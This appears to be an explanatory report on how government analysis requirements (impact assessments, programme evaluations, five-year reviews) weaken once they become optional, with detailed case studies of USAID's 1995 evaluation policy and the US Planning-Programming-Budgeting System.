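# Why mandated analysis requirements erode once they become optional

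## What analysis requirements are and how they become optional

An analysis requirement is a rule that an organisation must produce a plan, an evaluation, an assessment or a cost-benefit study in connection with a decision. Governments have imposed such requirements on their own agencies for decades. An American agency that writes a major regulation may have to estimate its costs, including those to state governments, and its effect on small firms. A British department must often review a regulation after five years to check whether it worked. Many of these requirements weaken over time. Some are removed, while others stay in force but agencies are allowed to skip the work, or skip it without permission. Lawmakers have recently begun to place similar requirements on companies that develop artificial intelligence, and the history of the older ones is some of the best evidence on whether the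 new ones will last.

### Why governments order analysis

Many of these requirements exist because the people who make a decision do not bear all of its consequences. Congress passed the Regulatory Flexibility Act in 1980 out of concern that new rules were hardest on small businesses and towns, which have fewer staff to deal with them, according to *Regulatory Flexibility Act* (2025) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 responded to a similar complaint, that federal rules made states, cities and companies spend money the federal government did not provide.

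Other requirements exist because decisions can become outdated. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which scrutinises departments' assessments of their regulations, gives this reason for Britain's five-year reviews in *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026). It says that a regulation rests on the evidence available when it was made, and that without a review there is no systematic way to find out whether it is still appropriate.

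Neither American act forbids costly rules. As Fantone (2011) explained to Congress on GAO's behalf in *Federal Mandates*, the 1995 act generates information for decision-makers. It leaves the decision to them. An agency can therefore skip the analysis and still issue the same rule, unless somebody stops it.

The products vary widely. One is a plan, which sets out what an organisation means to achieve. The U.S. Code's *Agency strategic plans* section requires the head of each federal agency to publish one by early February of the year after a presidential term begins. The U.S. Treasury built its latest plan around five goals, including wider access to capital, after interviews with 76 senior officials.

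An evaluation is a systematic study of whether a programme worked and why. RPC's *Post Implementation Reviews* (2019) describes an evaluation of British medical standards for drivers with diabetes. The reviewers found that the rules banned people for at least a year if their attacks of low blood sugar happened only during sleep, though such drivers posed little risk on the road. The licensing agency recommended a ban of three to six months instead. Clapp-Wincek and Blue's *Evaluation of Recent USAID Evaluation Experience* (2001) defines monitoring as collecting data repeatedly to see whether an activity is going to plan, without analysing causes. Monitoring would probably have missed the problem with the diabetes rules, because a monthly count of suspended licences would have shown the rules being applied as written.

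A cost-benefit analysis compares the total costs and benefits of a project or rule in money terms. In 2008 British officials estimated that ending a contract for telephone sales of vehicle registration marks would save £847,000 a year. A later review put the saving at nearly £1 million, but found that the other benefits of the same package had fallen well short of the estimate. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) has seen very few reviews that compare estimates with results.

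### The four parts of a requirement

An analysis requirement has four parts: a trigger that determines whether it applies to a given case, required content, a reviewer who checks the work, and a consequence for an organisation that does not comply.

The Regulatory Flexibility Act contains all of them. A proposed regulation triggers the analysis unless the head of the agency certifies that it would not have a "significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities". The analysis must describe the likely impact on small organisations and alternatives that would soften it. The agency publishes the analysis with the proposed rule and again with the final rule, adding its answers to public comments. The reviewer is the Office of Advocacy, an independent office inside the Small Business Administration (SBA), which comments on rules and reports on agencies' compliance. Since 1996,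 a small business harmed by a final rule has been able to challenge the agency's compliance in court.

Crawford and Ostrom's *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995) sorts the statements that govern behaviour into rules, norms and shared strategies. A rule says what must be done and carries an "or else", a sanction for breaking it. A norm has the "must" without the sanction, and a shared strategy has neither. An analysis requirement without a sanction is therefore only a norm, even if it is in an act of parliament. Somebody also has to be able to apply the sanction. An outside enforcer is a court, legislature, budget office, auditor or regulator that can penalise or block an organisation that skips the analysis. The Office of Advocacy is only a reviewer, because it can criticise a regulation but cannot block it.

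### Five routes to optional status

| Route | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | All four parts, or the detailed content alone if repeal stops at the implementing rules | After partial repeal, a bare duty in the statute |
| Discretionary trigger | The trigger, as a test that binds the agency | Content, reviewer and consequence, for cases the agency admits |
| Exemptions and waivers | The trigger, for a class of cases or a single case | All four parts everywhere else |
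| Non-enforcement | The consequence | Trigger, content and usually a reviewer |
| Replacement by encouragement | The binding trigger and the consequence | Content, as advice |

Repeal is easiest where the duty rests on an executive order or directive, because the next administration can withdraw it without a vote. *Performance Management and Budgeting in the Federal Government* (Congressional Research Service, 2005) notes that the White House imposed a government-wide budgeting system by directive in 1965 and voided it in 1971, and that zero-base budgeting, also imposed administratively, lasted only from 1977 to 1981. Congress established their successor, the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, by statute.

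A statute can also stay in force while the regulations that specify how to follow it are removed. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions. In January 2026, the White House Council on Environmental Quality finished removing every version of its regulations on how to do so (CEQ, 2026). In February, the Interior Department rescinded over 80 percent of its own NEPA rules, including the requirement to analyse direct, indirect and cumulative impacts, and moved its policies to a handbook, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*. Agencies must still do a study, but the rules now specify much less about what it must contain.

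A trigger is discretionary when the organisation itself judges whether the condition is met. The Regulatory Flexibility Act defines neither "significant" nor "substantial", and the Congressional Research Service (2021) calls the agency's threshold decision "key", because an agency that certifies that a rule falls below the threshold doesn't have to do the analysis. GAO reviewed 195 significant final rules from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that were subject to the act. Agencies had certified 142 of them, or 73 percent, at the proposal stage.

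Whether that figure reveals abuse is disputed. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2025) accused agencies under President Biden of certifying important rules unlawfully, and complained that agencies did not consider small entities in 65 percent of the largest rules. Its letter is openly partisan, and the 65 percent combines certified rules with rules that fell outside the act for other reasons. A rule can also have a large effect on the economy but little effect on small firms, as when the costs of a Medicare change fall on federal and state governments. GAO read 55 certifications from four agencies and found that they generally met the legal requirements, but several did not disclose what threshold the agency had used for "significant" or "substantial". The act doesn't define these terms, so an outsider has little basis for proving a certification wrong when it omits the threshold.

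Lawmakers write exemptions into analysis requirements in advance. Fantone listed 14 reasons why a regulation would escape the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act. The regulation might come from an independent agency such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, or skip the proposal stage. The act's $100 million threshold covers only direct spending, so a rule could cut an industry's revenues by more than that in a year and still not trigger the act. Of 452 major rules in fiscal years 2000 to 2009, only 59 triggered it. Many of the others distributed money and imposed no new costs, so evasion doesn't fully explain the low share.

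A waiver exempts a single case from an acknowledged duty, and the person who grants it may be the one who wants the exemption. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) dealt with laws on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farm policy that the Commission had proposed without impact assessments. The Commission's rules allow this in urgent cases but do not define urgency. It had relied on changing political priorities in one case and on street protests in another. The Ombudsman concluded that this reading was so broad that any situation could count as urgent if the Commission's leaders decided it was. A waiver that broad is hard to distinguish from a discretionary trigger. In April 2026 the Commission published parameters for urgency, but they include a "political context creating a need for urgent action",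 so it keeps most of its discretion.

A requirement can become optional through non-enforcement, without any change to its text. Britain's five-year reviews are generally a statutory duty, yet RPC (2025) recalled that in 2021 departments were completing only 40 percent of them on time. RPC counted 85 outstanding reviews in April 2025 and 47 in both December 2025 and May 2026. The energy department promised to clear its backlog by autumn 2025, and then by April 2026, but missed both dates. RPC responded by writing to the departments' top officials and publishing a league table. These steps had some effect, since the backlog nearly halved in 2025 and the Ministry of Justice cleared its list entirely, but departments that ignored the letters faced no consequence beyond further letters.

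In a newer case, a 2024 US law requires agencies to review progress on their strategic goals every year. GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2026) found that none of four agencies had fully implemented the requirement, and the State Department would not confirm that it planned a review in 2026. This may partly be a slow start, because the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued its guidance only in August 2025.

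Encouragement weakens a requirement further, because an agency can skip the work without breaking any rule. In 1995 the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID) replaced a requirement to evaluate every project with advice to evaluate when managers saw a need. OMB's *Section 290—Evaluation and Evidence-Building Activities* (2025) makes the same instructions on planning evaluations binding on the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act and "strongly encouraged" for the rest.

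### Lapse, hollowing and substitution

The simplest measure of decline is the coverage rate:

**coverage rate = analyses done ÷ cases in scope**

A lapse is a fall in the coverage rate. A fall in the number of reports is weaker evidence of a lapse, because the number of projects may have fallen too. Suppose an aid agency must evaluate every project. One year it runs 100 projects and completes 80 evaluations, a coverage rate of 80 percent. It then merges small projects into larger ones, and the next year it runs 50 projects and completes 40 evaluations. The number of reports has halved, but the coverage rate is still 80 percent. If the agency had kept all 100 projects and completed 40 evaluations, the coverage rate would have fallen to 40 percent, which is a lapse.

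OMB has told agencies to combine two required documents, a multi-year list of research questions and an annual evaluation plan, into a single "Evidence Plan" from the 2027 planning cycle. This will halve the number of documents, although the required elements carry over. Britain's 47 overdue reviews are a backlog, and we can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many reviews fell due.

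The coverage rate depends on which rules are counted in the denominator. Agencies wrote an initial small-business analysis for all 53 of the proposed rules that they did not certify, so coverage is 100 percent if only those rules are counted. It is 27 percent of the 195 rules subject to the act, and 19 percent of all 283 significant final rules in the period, 88 of which never had a proposal stage. Agencies also chose to analyse 11 rules that they had certified, which would raise the 27 percent to about 33. When agencies decide which rules need analysis, and only those rules are counted, coverage can look perfect however often they opt out. The denominator should therefore depend on a condition that the agency does not control, which here means using the 195 rules subject to the act. The 27 percent still understates compliance, because some certified rules did not affect small firms. In 10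 of the 55 certifications that GAO read, the agency had found no impact on small entities.

Coverage can also hold steady under hollowing, where an organisation still produces the analysis, but too late, too weak or too biased to affect the decision. Under substitution, the work continues under another name or in a less formal shape. American agencies may fold their small-business analysis into the broader cost-benefit study that a presidential order requires, and a search for stand-alone documents would miss it. The European Commission's urgent proposals show both hollowing and substitution. The Commission replaces the impact assessment with an "analytical document" and allows itself up to three months after adopting a proposal to publish it. By then the document cannot affect the Commission's own choice. It may still inform the European Parliament and the member states, though the complainants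 pointed out that some urgent laws pass within months.

There are three competing explanations for why coverage falls once a duty becomes optional. One is that analysis burdens the people who produce it more than it benefits them, so they stop when they are allowed to, even if others would have gained from it. Another is that only unused analysis disappears, because decision-makers keep paying for the analysis they rely on. The third is that requirements last only where outsiders can enforce them, regardless of how burdensome the analysis is or who reads it.

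## The view that analysis stops because its costs fall on those who produce it

The idea that analysis burdens its producers more than it benefits them goes back at least to "The Self-Evaluating Organization", a 1972 essay by the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky that is now a chapter of his *The Art and Craft of Policy Analysis* (2018). Wildavsky began by assuming that organisations should evaluate their own work and asking why most don't, but by the end he was wondering why any of them do.

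Wildavsky argues that evaluation and organisation tend to conflict. An evaluator compares what a programme does with its objectives, and may conclude that either the programme or the objectives should change. The people in an organisation run existing programmes for existing clients, and they usually want both to continue. If an evaluation leads to change, somebody has to bear the disruption, and one part of the essay is headed "Who Will Pay the Costs of Change?" An organisation can set up a separate evaluation unit, but then the lower-level staff who administer the programmes bear the disruption from whatever the unit recommends.

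Suppose the manager of a five-year foreign aid project to teach literacy could commission an evaluation in its fourth year. The manager would have to find the money, write the instructions, hire a team and supervise it for a month. If the findings are bad, the manager's reputation and budget may suffer, while most of the benefit from useful findings would go to whoever designs the next literacy project, perhaps in another country, after the manager has moved to another post. Even a conscientious manager could skip the evaluation simply because they are busy.

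### The official's choice as an inequality

The argument reduces to a short rule. An official does the analysis when

**b + p·s ≥ c**

Here b is the official's benefit from the analysis, p is the chance of being caught skipping it, s is the sanction for skipping it, and c is the cost to the official, including staff time, money and the risk of embarrassing findings. The benefit to everybody else does not appear because the official does not receive it.

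For example, an office might be able to do ten evaluations at a cost of 10 each. The private benefits are 2 for the evaluation least useful to the office, 4 for the next, and so on up to 20. While evaluations are required, skipping one carries a 40 percent chance of a sanction of 20, so the expected sanction is 8. The office does all ten, because even for the least useful evaluation, the benefit plus the avoided sanction (2 + 8) equals the cost. If the requirement becomes optional, the expected sanction drops to zero and only the six evaluations with a private benefit of at least 10 are worth doing, so the coverage rate falls from 100 to 60 percent.

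Whether this is a loss depends on what the four abandoned evaluations were worth to people outside the office. The office has no reason to consider that value, so it makes the same decision whatever the value is. The evaluations would have cost 40 and brought the office 20, so the office is 20 better off without them. Dropping them was sensible if they were worth nothing to anyone else, but a mistake if they were worth more than 5 each on average to outsiders. At 30 each, everyone taken together is 100 worse off.

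Costs matter as well as sanctions. If an agency loses staff, for example, each evaluation takes up a larger share of the remaining staff's time. The table shows how many of the ten evaluations an agency completes when the cost rises from 10 to 14.

| Cost of each evaluation | With an expected sanction of 8 | With no sanction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 14 | 8 | 4 |

The inequality has consequences that evidence could contradict, even though any lapse is easy to explain this way after the fact because nobody can observe b or c directly. If it holds, an agency relieved of a duty will spend the time saved on whatever is still compulsory. Agencies will not voluntarily produce broad studies, which are expensive and mostly help other people. They will also drop evaluations that might embarrass their sponsors sooner than flattering ones.

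### USAID makes evaluation optional

USAID, the main American aid agency until 2025, left an unusually detailed record of what happened after it made project evaluations optional. Before 1995, it normally evaluated each project at the midpoint and again at the end. Guidance issued in November 1995 left the decision to managers, stating that "Evaluations are not required as a matter of formality."

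Fewer and fewer reports then reached the agency's library in Washington, and its evaluation centre hired Clapp-Wincek and Blue to find out why. Both had worked on evaluation inside USAID for years, and Blue had helped to create the centre, so they knew the system well but were not neutral about the value of evaluation. They went through the library's records, reviewed 128 reports, emailed a questionnaire to 283 staff in the agency's country offices, known as missions, and visited six of its 74 posts, including Moscow and Nairobi.

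The counts that had worried the agency were 425 evaluations in 1993, 497 in 1994, 342 in 1995, 240 in 1996 and 139 in 1997. Clapp-Wincek and Blue counted 104 for 1998. The two ends of the series come from different counting methods. Taken at face value, they show a fall of 79 percent in four years, and *Lost Opportunities and Constraints in Producing Rigorous Evaluations of USAID Health Projects* (Teller 2008) still used that figure to describe the decline.

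Clapp-Wincek and Blue therefore recounted the 1995 evaluations by their own rules, excluding duplicates and completion reports, which recorded what a project had done but generally did not explain why. This left 253 evaluations for 1995, compared with 104 for 1998, a fall of 59 percent. The library had received only 68 for 1999, but reports usually took several years to arrive, so they doubled this figure to 136, which would be a 46 percent fall from 1995.

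The recount also shows which evaluations disappeared. The last column applies the same doubling to each type.

| Type of evaluation | 1995 | 1998 | 1999 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midterm | 92 | 12 | 18 |
| Final | 94 | 41 | 42 |
| Other | 67 | 51 | 76 |
| Total | 253 | 104 | 136 |

The number of midterm evaluations fell by 87 percent between 1995 and 1998 and the number of final ones by 56 percent, while all other kinds fell by 24 percent. The breakdown by type is rough, because many reports do not specify their type and titles can be misleading. Still, the steepest falls were in the two kinds prescribed under the old practice.

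Two offices in the Bureau for Humanitarian Response come closest to a control group, because they went on requiring a midterm and a final evaluation of every activity. The Office of Food for Peace knew that this contradicted agency policy, but it had just adopted a new food aid policy and wanted to check that its programmes were moving in the new direction. The Office of Private and Voluntary Cooperation, which funded charities, seems to have kept the rule to learn from its projects. It also gave some charities grants to build up their own evaluation work.

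The bureau's guidance put the duty into every grant agreement, and this affected projects elsewhere in USAID. Many charities also had agreements with other parts of the agency, and some planned evaluations for those because they did not know that the general requirement had been dropped. Some USAID staff made the same mistake: 12 of the 93 whose questionnaires Clapp-Wincek and Blue tabulated were unaware of the change. The inequality depends on the sanction that the decision-maker expects, so a repealed rule can still affect decisions for a while if people have not heard of the repeal.

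Clapp-Wincek and Blue did not count the bureau's evaluations separately, so we can't tell from their figures how far its coverage exceeded that of the rest of the agency. They noted that not all of the surviving midterms came from the bureau, so a few managers elsewhere either chose to do one or thought they had to. Even a separate count would not have shown whether the bureau's rule caused the difference, because an office that insists on evaluation despite its agency's policy probably values evaluation more than most, and might have done more of it without a rule.

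### Other explanations for the fall

The timing suggests that the rule change was not the only cause of the decline. The count peaked in 1994 and fell by almost a third in 1995, but the new guidance came out only in November 1995. Managers may have anticipated it, and some 1995 reports may have arrived late, but a rule issued in November can't explain most of a fall that ran through the whole year. It could explain more of the later drop in the old series, from 342 to 139 in two years.

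Staff cuts are another possible cause. Teller lists a sharp reduction in technical staff among the proposed causes, along with Vice President Al Gore's programme to "reinvent" government and the change of guidance itself. Clapp-Wincek and Blue add that USAID stopped training its staff for five years just as it made every team leader responsible for deciding when and how to evaluate. With fewer staff and no training, each evaluation took more work for the people who remained. In the example of the ten evaluations, raising the cost to 14 loses two even with the sanction in place, abolishing the sanction alone loses four, and doing both loses six. USAID did both within a few years, so the totals alone don't show how much each contributed.

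Many evaluations also took place but never reached the library. Clapp-Wincek and Blue found 33 unsubmitted reports at the six posts, plus others in Africa that the visiting evaluator couldn't carry. At the same rate, all 74 posts would have held about 400, more than twice what the library had received for 1998 and 1999 together. This is only a rough estimate, because the six posts were not a random sample and some of the reports may have been there for years.

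Missions may well have withheld a larger share of their reports after 1995 than before. The 1995 guidance made contractors and charities responsible for submitting final reports, and many of them began handing in "final drafts" to avoid publishing something the mission might later criticize. The 59 percent fall therefore probably overstates how much evaluation declined. Clapp-Wincek and Blue still concluded, after allowing for the missing reports, that the agency was doing less formal evaluation than in the mid-1990s.

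The missing reports also lend some support to this view. Sending a report to Washington takes time and can cause embarrassment, and it helps people the sender doesn't know. When asked about sending reports, one programme officer guiltily pulled the instructions out of a deep stack of paper. Another official, who was designing a type of programme that USAID had run for five years, asked Washington for past evaluations. Washington had none on file, so the official had to write to the missions one at a time.

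None of these figures is a coverage rate, either. USAID was moving its work into fewer, larger contracts during these years, so there may have been less to evaluate.

None of these rival explanations easily accounts for the differences in the table. Fewer projects, fewer staff or worse filing at USAID should have reduced the counts of midterm, final and other evaluations by broadly similar amounts. But midterms fell more than three times as steeply as evaluations outside the old pattern. That gap is hard to explain unless ending the requirement mattered, and it is better evidence of that effect than the fall in the total.

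### Where the time went

Clapp-Wincek and Blue received 94 replies to their 283 questionnaires, a poor response rate, and staff with strong views on evaluation were probably the most likely to answer. Of the 93 respondents tabulated, 42 said that ending the universal requirement had saved time and eased their burden, and 28 said that it had changed nothing. Some warmly welcomed the change, and one wrote that the compulsory midterm and final evaluations had mainly kept consultants employed and existing projects going. If that is right, many of the evaluations that disappeared were no loss. A different explanation of why analysis lapses starts from this possibility.

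Other work soon filled the saved time. One manager said that he spent 90 percent of his time on required tasks, and that evaluation had trouble reaching the top of the list for the remaining 10 percent. Evaluation now competed for attention with monitoring, which was required. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 obliged agencies to report their results to Congress every year, and USAID built a large system of indicators to supply the figures. Mission directors discussed monitoring at their conferences, headquarters sent repeated cables about it, and almost all of the available technical help was for monitoring, data collection and planning.

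This is what the cost argument predicts. For many of the people who used it, monitoring was a poor substitute for evaluation, and they did it because they had to, since 44 respondents said they could not learn from the monitoring system why programmes were working or failing. Fewer respondents, 26, said that monitoring had largely replaced the need for evaluation, which would fit a more favourable explanation, that managers had found a cheaper tool that did the same job.

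Fourteen respondents said that losing the requirement had made evaluations harder to do, and 11 said it had made a budget for them harder to justify. This happened because contractors and charities carry out more than 95 percent of USAID's programmes under agreements that allocate the money in advance. A compulsory evaluation could go into the agreement at the start. A manager who later noticed a problem and wanted an evaluation had to find unallocated money, change the contract, and then hire an outside team, which took five or six months by the quick route and often about a year. One manager said that "the contract officer" really decided whether an evaluation would happen.

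The simple inequality wrongly treats the cost of analysis as independent of the rule. At USAID, the requirement gave reluctant managers a reason to evaluate and reserved money and time for willing ones. Its removal affected both groups, and some of the evaluations that lapsed were ones managers wanted.

### The cost of bad news

Analysis takes time and money, and it can also put a mission's budget at risk. For a while in the 1990s, staff in Washington based mission budgets partly on the progress that missions reported, so it became risky to report anything except success. Clapp-Wincek and Blue describe the result as "if you don't ask, you don't fail, your budget isn't cut". The agency later changed the guidance because of the distortions this caused.

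The best evidence that exposure mattered separately from expense is that some studies were not called evaluations. A fifth of the 1998 and 1999 reports that Clapp-Wincek and Blue reviewed did not have "evaluation" in the title, and most of these were "assessments". One official openly preferred assessments. An evaluation came with a form that required follow-up within six or twelve months, even if the project was over, and evaluations often preceded cuts. Assessments had no such form, and no office in the mission was in charge of them.

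The USAID mission in Kenya carried out three assessments of its democracy work in five years. Clapp-Wincek and Blue thought these could not have been cheaper than evaluations. If cost had been the main deterrent, the mission should have cut back on all studies. Instead it paid for several that it called assessments, and so was not expected to circulate the findings or explain its progress. Assessments may also have been more convenient, since they can cover a whole sector and its politics, while an evaluation is about USAID's own programme.

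Substitution was sometimes done in good faith. In Armenia, mission staff assessed their own programmes carefully. Before the democracy assessment, they agreed which organisations to look at and what to ask, and afterwards they switched from training political parties directly to civic education. The only written product was a memorandum to the mission director. The programme officer said that they should probably send paperwork to Washington, but that this way was more useful and more efficient. That was true for the mission, but colleagues running democracy programmes in other countries got nothing from it.

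Missions also seem to have leaned towards flattering subjects. Washington sent a cable every year asking for success stories, and one mission's evaluation officer said that this was the only time he heard from his counterpart at headquarters. One mission asked for an appendix of success stories in its instructions for most evaluations. One of that mission's evaluations ran short of time and money and concentrated on the more positive of its two cases. In a few instances, a contractor or charity with friends in Congress avoided evaluation, once by failing for many months to find a date for it.

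These examples come from interviews and questionnaire comments. Clapp-Wincek and Blue had no independent measure of which projects were failing, so they could not test whether failing projects went unevaluated more often than successful ones. Their evidence for this prediction is suggestive at most. They did not blame the staff, whom they described as "not ill intentioned, not lazy, just responding to the incentives and pressures they faced".

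### The deeper evaluations that were supposed to follow

In 1995, USAID intended managers to stop producing routine reports and put the effort into fewer, more comprehensive studies of whether aid was achieving its goals. If they had done so, a fall in the number of evaluations would have been a sign of success.

Clapp-Wincek and Blue found that most of the new reports looked much like those of the early 1990s. Nearly all covered a single contract or grant. Most used what they call the "fly-in" method, in which a team arrives for four to six weeks and interviews mission staff, project staff and some local people, often chosen by the organisation under evaluation. The team has no time for a representative sample and frequently tells the manager what the manager already knew. Clapp-Wincek and Blue found only one evaluation that went back to a project long after it ended, a study of education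 in Ecuador 25 years on, though they did not count studies by the agency's central evaluation office.

One exception was the Moscow mission, which commissioned an evaluation comparing four programmes for small and medium-sized businesses and was using it to redesign its whole approach to business development. Moscow had advantages that most missions lacked, including a nearly full-time monitoring and evaluation officer and its own budget for design and evaluation. In terms of the inequality, these advantages made evaluation less of a burden on the mission.

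The projected figures for 1999 offer limited support for a more hopeful view. Evaluations that were neither midterm nor final fell from 67 in 1995 to 51 in 1998, then rose to a projected 76 in 1999. This category includes any study that a manager ordered for a particular reason, so deeper work should have shown up here. But the projection assumes that the 38 reports received would double. Offices in Washington also initiated most of the evaluations in this group, while missions, which were supposed to use their new freedom, were responsible for few.

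Meanwhile, in many places USAID's partner organisations carried on the old midterm and final evaluations. At one mission, USAID initiated one evaluation and its partners initiated more than ten. Several charities said they would evaluate their work whether or not anybody required it. This tempers Wildavsky's pessimism, because these organisations evidently benefited enough themselves to justify the work. They were closer to the projects than USAID's managers and could use the findings the next day.

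The benefit tended to stay with the producer, however. One company completed an impact assessment full of good data, then persuaded the mission to keep it private because rivals for an upcoming contract might learn from it. The mission planned to release it several months later, once the competition was over. Clapp-Wincek and Blue concluded that the partner organisations were learning from evaluation and that USAID was not, which is roughly what one would expect when the only evaluations left are those whose producers gain enough to justify the expense.

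### From the restored requirement to the end of the agency

USAID tried encouraging evaluations before it required them again. Revised guidance in September 2000 strongly recommended that missions evaluate, at least once, each of their strategic objectives, the broad goals under which they grouped their projects. Clapp-Wincek and Blue suggested eventually making the recommendation a requirement, after the agency had provided training and support. They proposed a different rule from the old one, in which every programme would be included in some evaluation at some point and a single study could cover several projects.

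The encouragement seems to have achieved little. According to *Does Foreign Aid Work?* (Lawson 2016), a report for Congress, American aid spending rose significantly in the first decade of the century while the number of evaluations fell. If the number of projects grew with spending, the share of projects evaluated fell even faster than the number of evaluations.

In January 2011 USAID introduced a policy that specified when to evaluate, who was responsible and how much money to set aside. Large projects again needed an evaluation. The Lugar Center, a policy institute under former senator Richard Lugar, and MFAN, a coalition that campaigns for better aid, studied the effect on the number of evaluations in *From Evidence to Learning* (2017). USAID produced an average of 134 evaluations a year from 2006 to 2010 and 236 a year from 2011 to 2015, an increase of 76 percent.

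The earlier average is very close to the 136 projected for 1999, and the later one is not far below the 253 of 1995. These similarities may be partly luck, because different people made the counts using different definitions, and aid budgets had grown in between. They do not establish that there was one level for the years when evaluation was optional and another for the years when it was required.

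Like the fall, the rise had more than one cause. Over five years USAID trained 1,600 people in monitoring and evaluation and gave more staff clearly defined duties in that area. This reduced the cost of each evaluation while the new policy made skipping one harder to defend. Compliance was still incomplete. The Lugar Center and MFAN report that many bureaus and missions struggled to follow the policy on funding evaluations and evaluating every large project.

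The quality of evaluations appears to have risen with the surge of compulsory reports, at least in the early years, rather than falling back to the empty exercises that staff had complained about in the 1990s. A review that scored USAID evaluations on 37 criteria found that the average rose from 5.56 out of 10 in 2009 to 6.69 in 2012. The share that disclosed the limitations of their methods rose from 38 to 64 percent, and the share with specific recommendations rose from 58 to 77 percent. The 2011 policy covered quality as well as quantity, so a bare order to evaluate might not have had the same result.

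USAID imposed these requirements on itself. Congress put many of them into law only in 2016, with the Foreign Aid Transparency and Accountability Act, by which time most of the increase had happened. The State Department had adopted a similar policy in 2012 with much less success. An audit found that 40 percent of its bureaus had not completed the required number of evaluations, and that 45 percent of the documents they labelled evaluations did not meet the department's own definition. The Lugar Center and MFAN blame a lack of staff time and skills, little habit of evaluating, and the difficulty of judging diplomatic and military programmes. All of these make evaluations harder to produce, and a written rule with little backing was not enough to overcome them.

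In 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID, cancelled most of its programmes and moved the rest to the State Department. That left USAID with no projects to evaluate, so its record ends that year.

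## The view that only unused analysis disappears

One USAID employee found the old evaluations pointless, and defenders of discretion think the same of much compulsory analysis. They say a rule that covers every case produces many documents that nobody reads. When the rule goes, they expect the useful work to continue because decision-makers ask for it, so they see a fall in the coverage rate as less wasted work.

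The argument is strongest when evaluators are scarce. Suppose a department has 50 programmes and enough staff for 50 evaluator-years over a five-year cycle. If every programme must be evaluated, each gets one evaluator-year. But perhaps only ten programmes face a real decision in that time, and each needs three evaluator-years for a study good enough to inform it. A department free to choose would spend 30 evaluator-years on those ten and keep 20 for problems that come up later. The share of programmes evaluated could fall from 100 to 20 percent while the department's decisions became better informed.

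The example assumes that the department can tell in advance which ten programmes matter and that nobody outside it needs to know about the other 40. Much of the disagreement is about these two assumptions.

If only unused analysis disappears, valuable analysis should survive the end of a requirement, perhaps in a different form. Under the cost argument, officials drop whatever burdens them, so valuable analysis should disappear too. The best-known test is the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS), which the American government imposed on its civilian agencies in 1965 and cancelled six years later.

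### The Pentagon's system

PPBS began as a solution to a military problem. In the late 1940s each of the armed services submitted its own budget, with no overall guidance and no check for duplication. Hale (2021) writes in *Financing the Fight*, a history of Pentagon budgeting, that this embarrassed James Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense. The services knew very little about each other's forces, and at the end of the 1950s their budgets were still only loosely connected to defence plans.

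Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense in 1961 and introduced the new system with his comptroller, Charles Hitch. It divided decisions into three stages. In planning, officials assessed the threats to the country. In programming, they chose the ships, aircraft, troops and weapons to meet those threats over the next five years. In budgeting, they worked out the coming year's share of the cost.

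The system also grouped spending by purpose. For example, analysts looked at all the forces meant for nuclear retaliation together, whichever service owned them, so they could compare an Air Force bomber with a Navy submarine on cost and effectiveness. The five-year horizon revealed projects that were cheap to start but expensive to finish.

McNamara had political reasons for wanting this analysis. He believed that earlier secretaries had deferred to generals and admirals without understanding the consequences. Jones and McCaffery (2005), in *Reform of the Planning, Programming, Budgeting System, and Management Control*, conclude that the first motive for the system "had as much to do with control and politics" as with rational planning. McNamara's own staff did most of the analysis. The services were reluctant to take part, but they had to learn the new methods to compete for money. The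 analysis therefore had a powerful reader from the beginning, though the services under examination would have preferred to do without it.

### Johnson's order to the civilian agencies

In August 1965, President Lyndon Johnson announced that the whole government would adopt the Pentagon's budgeting system, promising it would make decision-making as up to date as the space programme. The Pentagon had several hundred analysts and had spent more than ten years developing its methods with contractors, according to GAO's *Performance Budgeting* (1997), but civilian agencies had less than six months to adopt them.

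The Bureau of the Budget, which later became OMB, issued the instructions in October as Bulletin 66-3. They were compulsory for 22 departments and agencies, and the Bureau encouraged 17 smaller ones to follow them. Each agency had ten days to name a responsible official, another 20 to propose broad categories for its work, and until 1 February 1966 to settle a final "program structure". An education agency might have secondary education as a category, vocational courses as a subcategory, and books and teachers as the elements at the bottom.

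Agencies then had to produce three kinds of document. A Program and Financial Plan set out what each programme was meant to achieve over several years, in quantities such as the number of people served. A Program Memorandum recommended what to do within a category, compared the costs and effectiveness of the alternatives, and stated the assumptions behind the estimates. Special Studies examined particular questions that agency heads, the Bureau or the analysts had raised.

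The Bureau scheduled these documents to reach its staff in time for the annual budget, but Bulletin 66-3 stated that the system would not by itself change the form of the requests that went to Congress. Agencies therefore kept two sets of figures, one arranged by purpose for PPBS and another by appropriation account for everyone else. In July 1967 the Bureau added a "crosswalk", a further document reconciling the two. A year later, in a commentary that Congress had requested, it conceded that the double system was confusing and an undue burden.

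Progress was slow. In November 1966 Johnson complained to his cabinet that too many agencies had barely started and that their leaders were not using the system for major decisions. The Bureau found that many Program Memoranda analysed no major alternatives, and it sharply reduced the number of issues it wanted them to cover. It also tried hard to make the system work. In the first two years agencies created almost 900 posts for PPBS, and within four years more than 4,500 staff had attended training.

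OMB discontinued the civilian system in 1971 "with remarkably little comment", as GAO puts it. Advocates of discretion can reasonably cite this as support, because if many senior officials had relied on the documents, some would probably have protested.

### Why the documents went unused

GAO mainly blames the isolation of PPBS. Its designers developed plans and measures apart from Congress, which decides what the government spends, and never agreed with Congress on the programmes' goals. Members of Congress complained that they could not see the PPBS documents and were at a disadvantage when debating how to divide the money. The executive branch also prepared its ordinary budget separately from PPBS.

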